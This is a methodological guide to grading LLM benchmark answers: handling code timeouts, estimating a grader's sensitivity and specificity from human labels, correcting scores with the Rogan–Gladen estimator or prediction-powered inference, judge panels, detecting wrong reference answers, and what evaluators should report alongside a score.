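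A sensible starting point is a limit of about five times the slowest reference time, with a minimum of 30 seconds. This roughly allows for a machine 1.3 times slower, a load that doubles the waiting time and model code half as fast as the expert's, which together multiply the time by 5.2. If the slowest reference takes eight seconds, the limit would be 40 seconds. Expert code may be unusually efficient, so it is worth testing the limit on models' answers too. The evaluator can run a few hundred stored functions with a ten-minute limit and count how many correct ones finish within various shorter times. If almost all finish within ten seconds and none takes between one and ten minutes, a two-minute limit would accept as many correct answers as the ten-minute one. The prompt should then state the chosen limit.

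After grading, the evaluator reruns every timed-out function on an idle machine of the same type, one at a time, with ten times the limit. This has to include the timeouts of all models, not just those whose scores look too low. The rerun separates the possible causes:

| What happens | Likely cause | Score with the limit | Score without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes within the original limit | load during grading | grade the returned value | same |
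| Finishes later | slow code | wrong | grade the returned value |
| Still doesn't finish | endless loop or very long search | wrong | wrong |
| Runs out of memory | large arrays or a tight cap | wrong | rerun with more memory |
| Returns a value, but the comparison times out | the grader | compare numerically or by hand | same |
| Server or network error | infrastructure | grade again | same |

Suppose the first grading gives a model 25 correct answers out of 70 (35.7%) and four timeouts. On the idle machine, two of the timed-out functions finish within the limit, one with the correct value and one with a wrong value. The third returns the correct value after 50 seconds, and the fourth never finishes. The corrected score is 26/70 (37.1%) with the limit and 27/70 (38.6%) without it. The evaluator should report both, because the difference between them shows how much of the model's result depends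 on the speed of its code.

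## Measuring a grader's errors and correcting the score

The only way to learn how often a grader is wrong is to have people mark some of the same answers. A few hundred human labels usually show whether the grader's errors raise or lower the score. They also let the evaluator estimate the score a perfect grader would have given.

### Drawing and labelling a sample

The sample should include stored responses from every tested model, because a grader may handle one model's notation well and another's badly. It should also oversample responses on which two different graders, such as a parser and an LLM judge, disagree. At least one grader is wrong on each of these, so they yield far more errors per label than ordinary responses do.

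Besides such disagreements, *MathArena* checks by hand any response that its review tool flags because it is very short, the parser failed on it, or the correct answer appears in the working but the parser did not extract it. These checks work well for correcting individual verdicts, but they don't give an error rate, because two graders can wrongly accept or reject the same answer. Measuring how often that happens requires labelling answers on which the graders agree.

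Two experts should label each response separately, without seeing either grader's verdict. They should judge whether the final answer means the same as the reference answer and, separately, whether the reference answer is right. If the form asks only whether the model was correct, a grader that followed a wrong reference will appear to have made a mistake. The form should also have a separate category for timeouts.

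Experts seem to agree much more readily about whether two answers are equivalent than about whether a problem is sound. The physicists working with Ansari and colleagues disagreed about 56 rejected answers. In 53 of these, they disagreed about whether the problem or its reference was faulty, and in the other three about whether the model or the grader had erred. The physicists had read an AI-written preliminary review of each case, which may have biased their labels towards it. For two other benchmarks, the team asked reviewers to outline their own solution before reading the reference, which is a better safeguard.

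A third expert can settle the remaining differences, but the evaluator should keep the original labels because the experts' rate of disagreement limits how precisely anyone can measure the grader's errors.

If the grader is private, an audit can show that something is wrong without showing what. For CritPt, Ansari and colleagues had physicists solve 56 of the 70 problems and used an LLM judge to compare GPT-5.6-Sol's answers with the physicists'. The model scored 82.6% on the original problem statements, so it would have scored 66.1% on all 70 even if it had failed the other 14 every time. Artificial Analysis had reported 32.3% on all 70. The new runs allowed tools and the old ones did not, which probably explains part of the gap. The rest could come from wrong official answers, the code-based grading or the new judge being too lenient, and we can't separate these causes using the published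 scores.

### Weighting an oversampled set

A sample with extra disagreements makes a grader look worse than it is, so each label has to count in proportion to the number of responses it represents. Suppose four models answer 500 problems each, and the evaluator wants the error rates of an LLM judge, with a parser as the second grader:

| Verdicts | Responses | Labelled | Correct, according to people | Weight |
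|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 1,400 | 100 | 99 | 14 |
| Both reject | 480 | 80 | 2 | 6 |
| Only the judge accepts | 100 | 100 | 90 | 1 |
| Only the parser accepts | 20 | 20 | 14 | 1 |

The weight is the number of responses divided by the number labelled. With weights, the judge accepts $14\times99+90=1{,}476$ correct answers and rejects $6\times2+14=26$, so its sensitivity is 98.3%. It accepts $14\times1+10=24$ wrong answers and rejects $6\times78+6=474$, so its specificity is 95.2%. The unweighted counts would have given a sensitivity of 92.2% and a specificity of 88.4%.

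Over half of the estimated false positives come from a single labelled response in the top row. The specificity would have been 97.9% if the sample had contained no such response, and 92.6% if it had contained two. An evaluator can calculate an interval for each rate with a bootstrap, which involves redrawing the labelled responses at random within each row, with repeats allowed, recomputing both rates, and doing this several thousand times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. Responses to the same problem should stay together in each redraw, because a grader that fails on one often fails on the others.

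Small samples give wide intervals even without weights. If a grader accepts 46 of 50 correct answers, its sensitivity is 92%, but the 95% interval runs from 81% to 97% by Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

### What agreement and kappa leave out

Many papers summarise a grader's reliability as the share of answers on which it agrees with people, or as Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e},$$

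where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own rate of acceptance. Neither number shows the direction of the errors. Here are three graders that each misjudge 50 of 1,000 answers, 900 of which are correct:

| Errors | Agreement | Kappa | Sensitivity | Specificity | Score (true value 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 false positives | 95% | 0.64 | 100% | 50% | 95 |
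| 25 of each | 95% | 0.72 | 97.2% | 75% | 90 |
| 50 false negatives | 95% | 0.77 | 94.4% | 100% | 85 |

The grader with the highest kappa gives a score five points too low, while one with a lower kappa gives the right score. Sensitivity and specificity are more useful than kappa because they show how often a grader rejects correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones.

*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gives a real example of one-sided errors despite high agreement. Two LLM judges agreed with a strict string-matching scorer on 96.6% and 95.9% of 1,770 outcomes, with kappas of 0.94 and 0.93. Most disagreements involved responses that the strict scorer couldn't parse, such as those with the answer line in bold. On the 1,515 outcomes it could parse, both judges agreed with it 98.2% of the time.

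A judge's kappa is also hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree with each other. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared the two in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. On one data set, the best judge reached 0.75 and people reached 0.92, so the judge had room to improve. On another, the best judge reached 0.62 and people only 0.56, so it would be hard to recognise a better judge using those labels.

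### The score equation

Once an evaluator knows a grader's sensitivity and specificity, the effect on a score follows from simple counting. Let $p$ be the model's true accuracy. Of all its answers, a share $p$ are correct, and the grader accepts a fraction of these equal to its sensitivity. The remaining $1-p$ are wrong, and it accepts a fraction of these equal to one minus its specificity. Adding the two gives

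$$\text{observed score}=p\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-p)\times(1-\text{specificity}).$$

Solving for $p$ gives the corrected score:

$$p=\frac{\text{observed score}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The denominator is Youden's $J$, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts correct and wrong answers at the same rate.

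Take a model A with a true accuracy of 0.80, and a grader with a sensitivity of 0.92 and a specificity of 0.98. The observed score is

$$0.80\times0.92+0.20\times0.02=0.740,$$

and the correction recovers the true value, $(0.740-0.02)/0.90=0.80$.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that a grader overstates low accuracies and understates high ones. The errors cancel where

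$$p=\frac{1-\text{specificity}}{(1-\text{sensitivity})+(1-\text{specificity})}.$$

The crossing point for the grader above is 20%, so it understates the accuracy of almost any model worth testing. In Lee and colleagues' example, the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, which puts the crossing point at 75%. That grader overstates the accuracy of models below 75% and understates it for models above. If its error rates are the same for all models, it also multiplies every gap between their scores by $J$, here 0.6.

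### When one correction for all models fails

The error rates often differ between models. Suppose a model B has a true accuracy of only 0.78 but writes its answers in plainer notation, so the grader's sensitivity for it is 0.98. Its observed score is

$$0.78\times0.98+0.22\times0.02=0.769.$$

B therefore leads A by 2.9 points although it is two points worse.

An evaluator who pools the labels from both models will find a sensitivity of about 0.95. Correcting both scores with this figure and a specificity of 0.98 gives

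$$\text{A}:\ \frac{0.740-0.02}{0.93}=0.774,\qquad \text{B}:\ \frac{0.769-0.02}{0.93}=0.805.$$

The order is still wrong, and B's lead has grown to 3.1 points. Any shared correction subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same $J$, so it can't change a ranking if $J$ is positive. Only separate rates for A and B recover 0.80 and 0.78.

High agreement with people doesn't prevent this problem. The grader's kappa is 0.81 on A's answers and 0.94 on B's, and both count as "almost perfect" on a common scale, where the threshold is 0.8. Arawjo (2026) simulated the problem in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*. For many agreement measures on numerical scores, the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist was highest when agreement was almost perfect. The risk was also present with kappa on right-or-wrong verdicts. Arawjo advises never running significance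 tests on raw judge scores.

### How uncertain the corrected score is

A corrected score has a wider interval than the raw one because the evaluator has only estimated the error rates. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance. Let $s$ be the observed score on $n$ responses, $q_1$ the sensitivity measured on $m_1$ correct answers, and $q_0$ the specificity measured on $m_0$ wrong ones:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)\approx\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{s(1-s)}{n}+\frac{p^2q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}+\frac{(1-p)^2q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}\right].$$

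For model A, suppose people label 200 randomly chosen responses, 160 of them correct and 40 wrong, and the grader alone marks another 500. The corrected score is 80.0, plus or minus 5.8 points. The raw score of 74.0 has a narrower interval, plus or minus 3.8 points, but that interval excludes the true value.

In this example, uncertainty about specificity accounts for less than 3% of the total variance. Labels on correct answers are therefore much more useful than labels on wrong ones, and under Lee and colleagues' allocation rule an evaluator would label about six correct answers for every wrong one. The evaluator can't know which answers are correct before labelling them, but the grader's verdicts are a good guide. If the evaluator uses verdicts to select answers, the labels must be weighted as described above.

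Simulation can replace the formula when the design is more complicated. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to decide whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same point. On labelled pairs, the model correctly identified 61 of the 70 that made the same point (its sensitivity) and 91 of the 94 that did not (its specificity). The study recomputed the corrected figure 10,000 times, each time redrawing the papers and both error rates. The calculation assumes that the error rates are the same across all 65,704 pairs, which is hard to establish from 164 labelled pairs.

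Skipping the correction is sometimes better. With 200 human labels, those labels alone would put model A's accuracy at 80.0 plus or minus 5.5 points, a slightly narrower interval than the corrected one. Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge does better, assuming it can mark an unlimited number of responses and has equal sensitivity and specificity. Both rates must be above about 85%. At 90%, the corrected judge does better only if the model's true accuracy is between 17% and 83%, and at 95%, only if it is between 6% and 94%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies, was accurate enough. Graders that are given a short reference answer are usually much more accurate.

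### Prediction-powered inference

People's labels and the grader's verdicts can also be combined. Prediction-powered inference starts from the labels and uses the grader only to adjust for a labelled sample that happened to be easier or harder than the rest:

$$\hat p=\text{people's score on the labelled set}+\lambda\,(\text{grader's score on the rest}-\text{grader's score on the labelled set}).$$

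Suppose people accept 79% of model A's 200 labelled responses and the grader accepts 73% of them. The grader accepts 74% of the other 500. The labelled sample was apparently slightly harder than the rest, so the estimate goes up. With $\lambda=1$, as in the original method, the estimate is $79+(74-73)=80\%$.

A refinement called PPI++ chooses the $\lambda$ that minimises the variance. For model A, the best value is about 0.53, which gives an estimate of 79.5% with an interval of about ±4.0 points. This interval is clearly narrower than those from the human labels alone or the Rogan–Gladen correction. If the grader's verdicts were useless, $\lambda$ would be close to zero and the estimate would rely almost entirely on the human labels.

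Arawjo's software package, evalstats, applies these corrections to standard statistical tests and gives no results if there are fewer than 15 human labels. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo considers a judge worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and people's is at least 0.4, and too poor if it is below 0.2. For the grader and model A, the squared correlation is 0.67.

Prediction-powered inference needs labels from the same model and the same mix of problems. Lee and colleagues show that labels from an older, less accurate model would bias the estimate. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still work if the grader's sensitivity and specificity were the same for both models. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) reports that most applications of prediction-powered inference to AI evaluation also assume that earlier results do not affect which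 labels are collected. An evaluator who keeps requesting labels for whichever models look closest needs one of the newer methods that allow for this.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared the methods on real answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from MMLU-Pro. The table gives Gemma's lead in percentage points with Mistral Large as the judge, and 95% intervals in brackets:

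| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

The shared correction made both errors worse, because dividing by a small $J$ magnifies any mismatch between the models. In biology, $J$ was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. Fiedler recommends checking $J$ for each model, and the difference between them, before trusting a correction. This check can reveal a problem, but passing it doesn't guarantee that the corrected result is right. In mathematics, the interval for the difference in $J$ included zero, yet the shared correction still produced a confident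 estimate of a deficit for Gemma that did not exist.

These judges were far worse than a good final-answer grader. The judge for IMO-AnswerBench had a $J$ of 0.98, so dividing by it would have almost no magnifying effect. The mathematics result is still a reason for caution in close comparisons, where a small leftover bias is enough to reverse the ranking.

Even separate corrections may be too imprecise to rank A and B. With 200 random labels for each, the Rogan–Gladen estimate of A's two-point lead has an interval of about seven points either way, treating the two samples as independent. If the question is only which model did better on these 500 problems, labelling every answer the grader rejected is more efficient. A has 130 of these, and labelling them would find all 32 false negatives. The other 70 labels can go to accepted answers. If all 70 turn out to be correct, it is unlikely that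 more than about 13 of the remaining 300 are wrong, and 13 errors would change A's score by 2.6 points.

### U-MATH's test of judges

Chernyshev, Polshkov and colleagues (2024), in *U-MATH*, released a public set of labelled solutions for testing judges on university mathematics. They took 271 problems that are hard to grade and collected one solution to each from each of four models, for a total of 1,084. They labelled the solutions using manual inspection and software that tests formal equivalence. The judge receives the problem, the reference answer and the solution.

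The judges they tested are now old, but their results show how much the score equation matters. The last column applies it to an imaginary model with a true accuracy of 60%:

| Judge | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) | F1 score | Score it would report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.5 | 89.5 | 74.8 | 41.7 |
| GPT-4o | 70.1 | 85.9 | 77.4 | 47.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.5 | 84.5 | 80.7 | 52.7 |
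| Qwen2.5 72B | 77.1 | 74.2 | 75.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 80.9 | 66.8 | 74.0 | 61.8 |

Among the judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranks first and Qwen2.5-Math last by F1 score, which reflects both false positives and false negatives. Yet Qwen2.5-Math would give the score closest to the true accuracy, because its many false positives happen to offset its false negatives. These errors would not cancel out for a model with a true accuracy of 90%, which Qwen2.5-Math would score at 76%.

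The judges' reliability also depended on which model had written the solution and how the judge was prompted. GPT-4o's F1 score was 81.8 on solutions from Llama 3.1 8B and 74.2 on those from Qwen2.5 72B. Replacing a general request to think step by step with a list of specific steps raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's F1 score from 69.1 to 80.7. Chernyshev and colleagues also found that better problem solvers were not always better judges.

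These error rates are unsuitable for correcting scores on the full U-MATH benchmark because the test set was designed to include problems that are hard to grade. The set is better suited to choosing between judges, and the evaluator still needs labels from the benchmark itself to correct its scores.

### ScienceArena's calibration against medallists

Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ScienceArena*, calibrated a judge for science olympiads, where markers give partial credit according to a rubric. Pairs of olympiad gold medallists marked five models' archived answers to the 2025 international physics and chemistry exams. Two judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then marked the same answers. Both judges' totals were within one point of the medallists' for every model on both exams, which are worth 30 and 60 points. Their scores on individual items also correlated strongly with the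 medallists', so the totals were not close only because errors cancelled out.

The judges reached this level of agreement only after the team added the medallists' reasoning to the prompt, required a separate score for each part of the rubric, and wrote rules for known difficult cases, such as chemistry answers that look alike. Some of the agreement may therefore come from fitting the judge to these answers. Each pair of medallists marked jointly, so there is no measure of how much two experts marking independently would have differed.

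A one-point difference in grading can change a medal result. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 36.7 points in chemistry, just above the gold-medal threshold of 36.6. For four exams from 2026, the team used a stricter version of the judge that rejects invalid output and retries, whereas the earlier version corrected impossible scores itself. The calibration is good evidence for the earlier version, but the stricter one needs its own check.

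### Replacing a judge and using several

A newer judge is not necessarily a better one. Yang and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 series on four sets of human judgments. They compared neighbouring versions with McNemar's test, which uses only the cases where one judge is right and the other is wrong. After correcting for running 18 such tests, they found a clear improvement only from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B, and only on two of the data sets. No MiniMax release differed from the one before it by more than 2.2 points. A different judge came first on each of the three sets of paired comparisons.

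In most of these tasks, the judge picks the better of two responses, so the results may not carry over to equivalence checks. Sensitivity to the order of the answers probably does carry over to some extent. MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two responses swapped places. An evaluator can test an equivalence judge for a similar sensitivity by swapping the reference answer and the model's answer in the prompt.

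An evaluator who replaces a judge can check the new one on answers that people have already marked, without any further human marking. The evaluator runs the new judge on those answers and recomputes sensitivity and specificity for each tested model. If either differs from the old judge's, old and new scores are not comparable until the evaluator has rescored the old responses with the new judge.

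A majority vote among several judges reduces errors only if the judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. Yang and colleagues measured how strongly the errors of repeated runs of one judge correlate, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. On one data set, the correlations were 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models. The researchers predict a panel's accuracy by assuming that the chance of a correct verdict varies from case to case, following a beta distribution whose spread depends on this correlation. Under this assumption, with a correlation of 0.7, a majority vote among three judges with 90% accuracy would be right only 90.4% of the time.

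This model predicted the accuracy of real panels to within two points, while predictions that assumed independent errors were typically off by eight or nine points. Asking Qwen3-1.7B five times instead of once raised its accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels of different models were also less accurate than they would have been if their errors were independent.

Adding a weak judge to a panel can make its verdicts worse. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) used language models to detect solutions that reach the right answer by an illegitimate shortcut. A panel of two strong judges agreed with experts 75.4% of the time, but adding a weaker third judge and taking the majority vote lowered this to 72.7%. When grading final answers, a second judge is more useful for finding cases that a person should check than for voting.

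Letting judges debate produced much larger changes. A panel pairing Qwen3-1.7B with a stronger model gained up to 31.7 points between the opening round and the final verdict. But the software recorded a vote for response A whenever it couldn't read an opening verdict, and it didn't log how often this happened. Some of the gain may therefore come from fixing parsing failures, like the spurious training gains that string-matching graders produced on MATH-500.

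### Finding wrong reference answers from response patterns

Labelling every reference answer is expensive, but the pattern of models' results shows where to look first. On a sound question, models with high overall scores should succeed more often than models with low ones. If the reference is wrong, the reverse can happen. Here are six models' results on two questions:

| Model | Total score | Sound question | Suspect question |
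|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | right | wrong |
| B | 90 | right | wrong |
| C | 85 | right | wrong |
| D | 70 | right | right |
| E | 60 | wrong | wrong |
| F | 50 | wrong | right |

With "right" counted as 1 and "wrong" as 0, the correlation with the total score is 0.87 for the sound question and −0.65 for the suspect one. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, prove that this correlation must be positive if the total score captures all the information in the results about a model's ability. They also use two signals based on how each question correlates with the others. One, the tetrachoric correlation, assumes that a result is right when an unobserved, continuous, normally distributed ability reaches a threshold.

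The researchers ranked the questions in nine benchmarks by average tetrachoric correlation and had experts check the 50 most suspicious in each. In the benchmark where this worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) were flawed. On GSM8K, the method found 16 flawed questions that an earlier manual revision had missed. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on GSM8K before that revision and second after it, according to the Stanford AI Lab.

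Many of the faults were in the grader. On a GSM8K question about the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". The team also had OpenAI's o1 review the first 100 questions, along with their reference answers and some sample responses. About 30 of these questions had a fault, and over 90% of the faults were in the grading. When o1 called a question faulty, it was right 98% of the time, so a language model can do much of the initial sorting before people check its reasons.

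The method needs results from many models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations, because similar models add little information. The method can also flag a good question that tests an unusual skill, since a model may be strong in that skill and weak overall. It cannot assess a question that every model fails, because there is no variation to correlate, even though a wrong reference answer is a likely cause.

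Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, uses a related statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model. Of the questions it flagged in several preference and multiple-choice benchmarks, 81% had a wrong or subjective label, compared with 3% of the others. Land also looks for AI models that agree unusually often with labels flagged as wrong, which can be a sign that they saw the benchmark's answers during training.

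An evaluator with only a few models can compare their answers and check the reference answer when several strong models agree on a different one. *FormInv* (2026) tested this by planting wrong labels in a set of true-or-false mathematical statements and flagging any label that at least six of eight models contradicted. The only planted error it missed was a "false" label on a statement that was in fact false, so there was no contradiction to find.

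Models can agree on a wrong answer, so their agreement doesn't prove that the reference is wrong. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found 134 of 1,500 questions in a visual benchmark where every readable answer was the same option and the reference was a different one. But when two of the models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64 to 74% of the time, compared with about 26% by chance. Shared mistakes should be rarer on questions without answer options, but they do happen, as with the missing minus sign on TPBench's supersymmetry problem.

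People have to solve the flagged problems themselves, preferably before they see the reference answer or the models' answers. If they change a reference, they also have to rescore the responses that had passed, because a response that matched the old reference may now be wrong.

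## Reporting how answers were graded

Readers can repeat or compare a score only if they know how the evaluator ran the benchmark. Epoch AI looked at four software libraries that run GPQA-Diamond, one of the simplest science benchmarks to set up. No two used the same prompt, and their default temperatures, which control how random a model's output is, ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied these settings for OpenAI's gpt-oss, the score ranged from 74% to 80%, though with only 198 questions the spread could be due to chance.

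### What to publish with a score

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Benchmark version and number of problems | corrections and removals change scores |
| Answer instruction, word for word | asking for an "Answer:" line instead of a box lowered Qwen3 scores by 20 to 42 points |
| Extraction rule, with its fallbacks in order | three rules scored the same GSM8K responses at 55%, 88% and 90% |
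| Tolerances and unit rules | 2.9 m passes against 3.0 m at 5% but not at 1% |
| Library versions | another version may parse an answer differently or take longer |
| Judge's exact version, settings and full prompt | two judges put different models first on Omni-MATH |
| Order of rules and judge | a judge that sees only rejected answers can't correct a wrong acceptance |
| Time limits, memory and hardware | a 24-second function can time out on a slower machine |
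| Counts of timeouts, refusals and unreadable answers, and how each scored | a zero may have nothing to do with the model's mathematics |
| Measured grader error, for each model | a grader may reject more of one model's correct answers |
| Where to find the responses, extracted answers and verdicts | other people can rescore them |

Papers need to report the judge's prompt in full because a single sentence in it can decide borderline cases. For example, IMO-AnswerBench's prompt includes an instruction to try to prove that a model's answer equals the reference answer before rejecting it.

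An evaluator also has to state how it scored errors, even if its usual policy is well known. When Epoch AI compared companies that host open models, it retried failed requests up to three times and counted any that still failed as wrong answers, which substantially lowered some hosts' scores. For its public benchmarking hub, it almost always resolves every error before reporting a score. Each policy suits its purpose, but the two sets of scores are not comparable.

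### A complete statement and a vague one

Here is a grading statement for an invented model on an invented physics benchmark:

> Model M (version of 1 October 2026) solved 398 of the 500 problems in PhysTest 2.1, or 79.6%. It had one attempt at each, no tools and at most 64,000 tokens per response. The prompt asked for a final answer with its unit in a box or, for 60 of the problems, a Python function in a code block. Grader 3.0 took the last box or code block and found an answer in 480 responses. The other 20 count as wrong; nine had reached the token limit, four were refusals and seven had no answer in the requested format. Math-Verify 0.8.0 with SymPy 1.13.3 accepted 331 of the 420 boxed answers, with a tolerance of 1% for measured quantities and none for integers. The remaining 89, including six comparisons that reached the five-second limit, went to Judge J (version of 14 September 2026,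 temperature 0) with the problem and the reference answer. The judge accepted 24 and rejected 63. Its output was unreadable three times running for the other two, so a physicist graded them and accepted one. Each of the 60 functions had one processor core (server type S), 8 GB of memory and 30 seconds of wall-clock time per test input. Of these, 41 returned correct values, 12 returned wrong values, three crashed and four timed out. When the four were rerun on an idle server of the same type, one finished in time with the correct values. The other three count as wrong, although one returned the correct values after 50 seconds. Two physicists independently checked all 102 rejected responses and a random 100 of the 398 accepted ones. They found six correct answers among the rejected responses, two that the extractor had missed and four that the judge had rejected, and one wrong answer among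 the accepted ones. The corrected score is 80.0%, with a 95% interval of 76.5% to 80.6% for grading error alone. The project's repository contains the prompts, the grader's code, the reference answers and every response, extracted answer and verdict.

The counts add up as follows:

| How the answer got its verdict | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No readable answer | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Accepted by the rules | 331 | 0 | 331 |
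| Judge | 24 | 63 | 87 |
| Physicist, after the judge failed | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Functions | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Total | 398 | 102 | 500 |

The corrected score comes from the physicists' check. One wrong answer among the 100 accepted answers they checked suggests about four among all 398, so the true number of correct answers is about $398+6-4=400$. The interval is much wider below the corrected score than above it because nobody checked the other 298 accepted answers.

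The vague version would be "Model M scored 79.6% on PhysTest, graded with an LLM judge". It is also misleading, since the judge decided only 87 of the 500 cases. Only the complete statement answers these questions:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How much of the score came from the judge? | 24 answers, or 4.8 points |
| Could a higher token limit have raised it? | by nine problems at most, or 1.8 points |
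| Did the extractor miss correct answers? | two, worth 0.4 points |
| Did the time limit on code matter? | one correct function was too slow, costing 0.2 points |
| Is the score more likely too high or too low? | probably 0.4 points too low, but it could be 3 points too high |

### Artificial Analysis's methodology

The November 2026 methodology from Artificial Analysis is much more detailed than most. For HLE-Diamond, a cleaned set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis reports using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at medium reasoning effort as the judge, with the benchmark's official judge prompt and response format. Anyone who had the models' responses could come close to repeating the grading.

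In its methodology, Artificial Analysis also warns readers not to compare certain scores. Its scores on the full Humanity's Last Exam cover 2,158 text-only questions, whereas 272 of the 1,000 HLE-Diamond questions include an image. Models that can't read images get only the text of those 272 but are still scored on all 1,000. If such a model got none of the 272 right, it could score at most 72.8%. Artificial Analysis gives a similar warning about GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long documents. It uses the same tasks as the benchmark's creator, Surge AI, but supplies the documents differently and uses another judge.

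The HLE-Diamond entry doesn't give the judge's error rate on these questions. It also gives no rule for unreadable verdicts and no date for the judge's version, so a reader can't tell whether the model behind the name has changed. The GDP.pdf entry does include a rule for failures. The company accepts a grading only when every criterion has a verdict, and errors and missing attempts score zero.

An error rate would be especially useful for HLE-Diamond, where one OpenAI model judges answers from both OpenAI's and competitors' models. For several other tests, Artificial Analysis uses judges from three companies to limit bias towards a judge's own company. It found minimal bias when it checked one such panel on legal documents. Short answers leave less room for favouritism than legal documents do, so any bias on HLE-Diamond is probably small.

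Providers sometimes block a question. Artificial Analysis acknowledges that this may lower a model's score and calls the effect immaterial, but it doesn't give the number of blocked questions with that claim. Reporting that number, even if it is small, would let readers judge the effect themselves.

### What laboratories report

Developers' results usually come with fewer details than outside evaluators' results. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. They checked for two basic settings, temperature and maximum response length, plus a few more for tasks in which the model works as an agent. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric. In 180 cases, both the developer and an outside evaluator had reported a result for the same model and benchmark. The outside evaluators'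 entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none.

These figures may exaggerate the problem. The collection draws on format converters, leaderboards and community contributions, so it may lack settings that a laboratory mentioned only in the text of its report. But neither of the two basic settings concerns grading, so a result could include both and still omit the extraction rule or judge prompt.

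Even the name of the benchmark can be ambiguous. Reuel and colleagues give the example of a claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH. Artificial Analysis reported that figure for MATH-500, a small subset of MATH.

When several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences could be due to chance, because the threshold does not account for sampling variation. Epoch AI found better agreement on GPQA-Diamond, where developers' scores match those from independent runs. However, that benchmark is multiple-choice, so the agreement may not extend to open answers.

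### Official guidance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks, in January 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft until the end of March. One of the draft's three parts covers analysis and reporting. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), this part advises evaluators to consider publishing results for each question as well as totals, and to qualify their claims. It describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

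Ten governments and regional bodies, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, issued joint guidance in July. This is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It still cites the NIST guide as a draft. It advises evaluators to:

- use the same grader and scoring criteria for every model in a comparison, even if the prompts differ;
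- check an LLM judge against people's verdicts on a representative sample;
- keep full logs of both the tested model and the judge;
- record the model's version and provider, the exact version of the code, and settings such as prompt templates and scoring configurations.

An evaluator who did all of this could write most of the PhysTest statement. However, the guidance is to keep logs and record settings, not to publish them, so an evaluator could follow it and still release only a percentage. "Scoring configurations" presumably include extraction rules and time limits, but the guidance doesn't list them. A more specific list would help, because evaluators who haven't yet seen a parser or timeout lower a score may not think to record these settings.

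Both documents are voluntary. According to the Network, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further and requires evidence that model evaluations are valid and reproducible.

### The FrontierMath correction

On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released version 2 of FrontierMath. According to the changelog, it corrected 123 problems and removed five in Tiers 1–3, and corrected 12 and removed seven in Tier 4. These changes affected 147 of the original 350 problems, or 42%. Epoch AI publishes its full prompt and code, and keeps version 1 available.

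The changelog doesn't show how much the scores changed. Removals alone can have a large effect on Tier 4, which shrank from 50 problems to 43. A model that solved 20 of the original 50 would have scored 40.0%. If none of those 20 were removed, its score would rise to 20/43, or 46.5%. If all seven removed problems were among those 20, its score would fall to 13/43, or 30.2%. The 12 corrected problems could move the score further in either direction.

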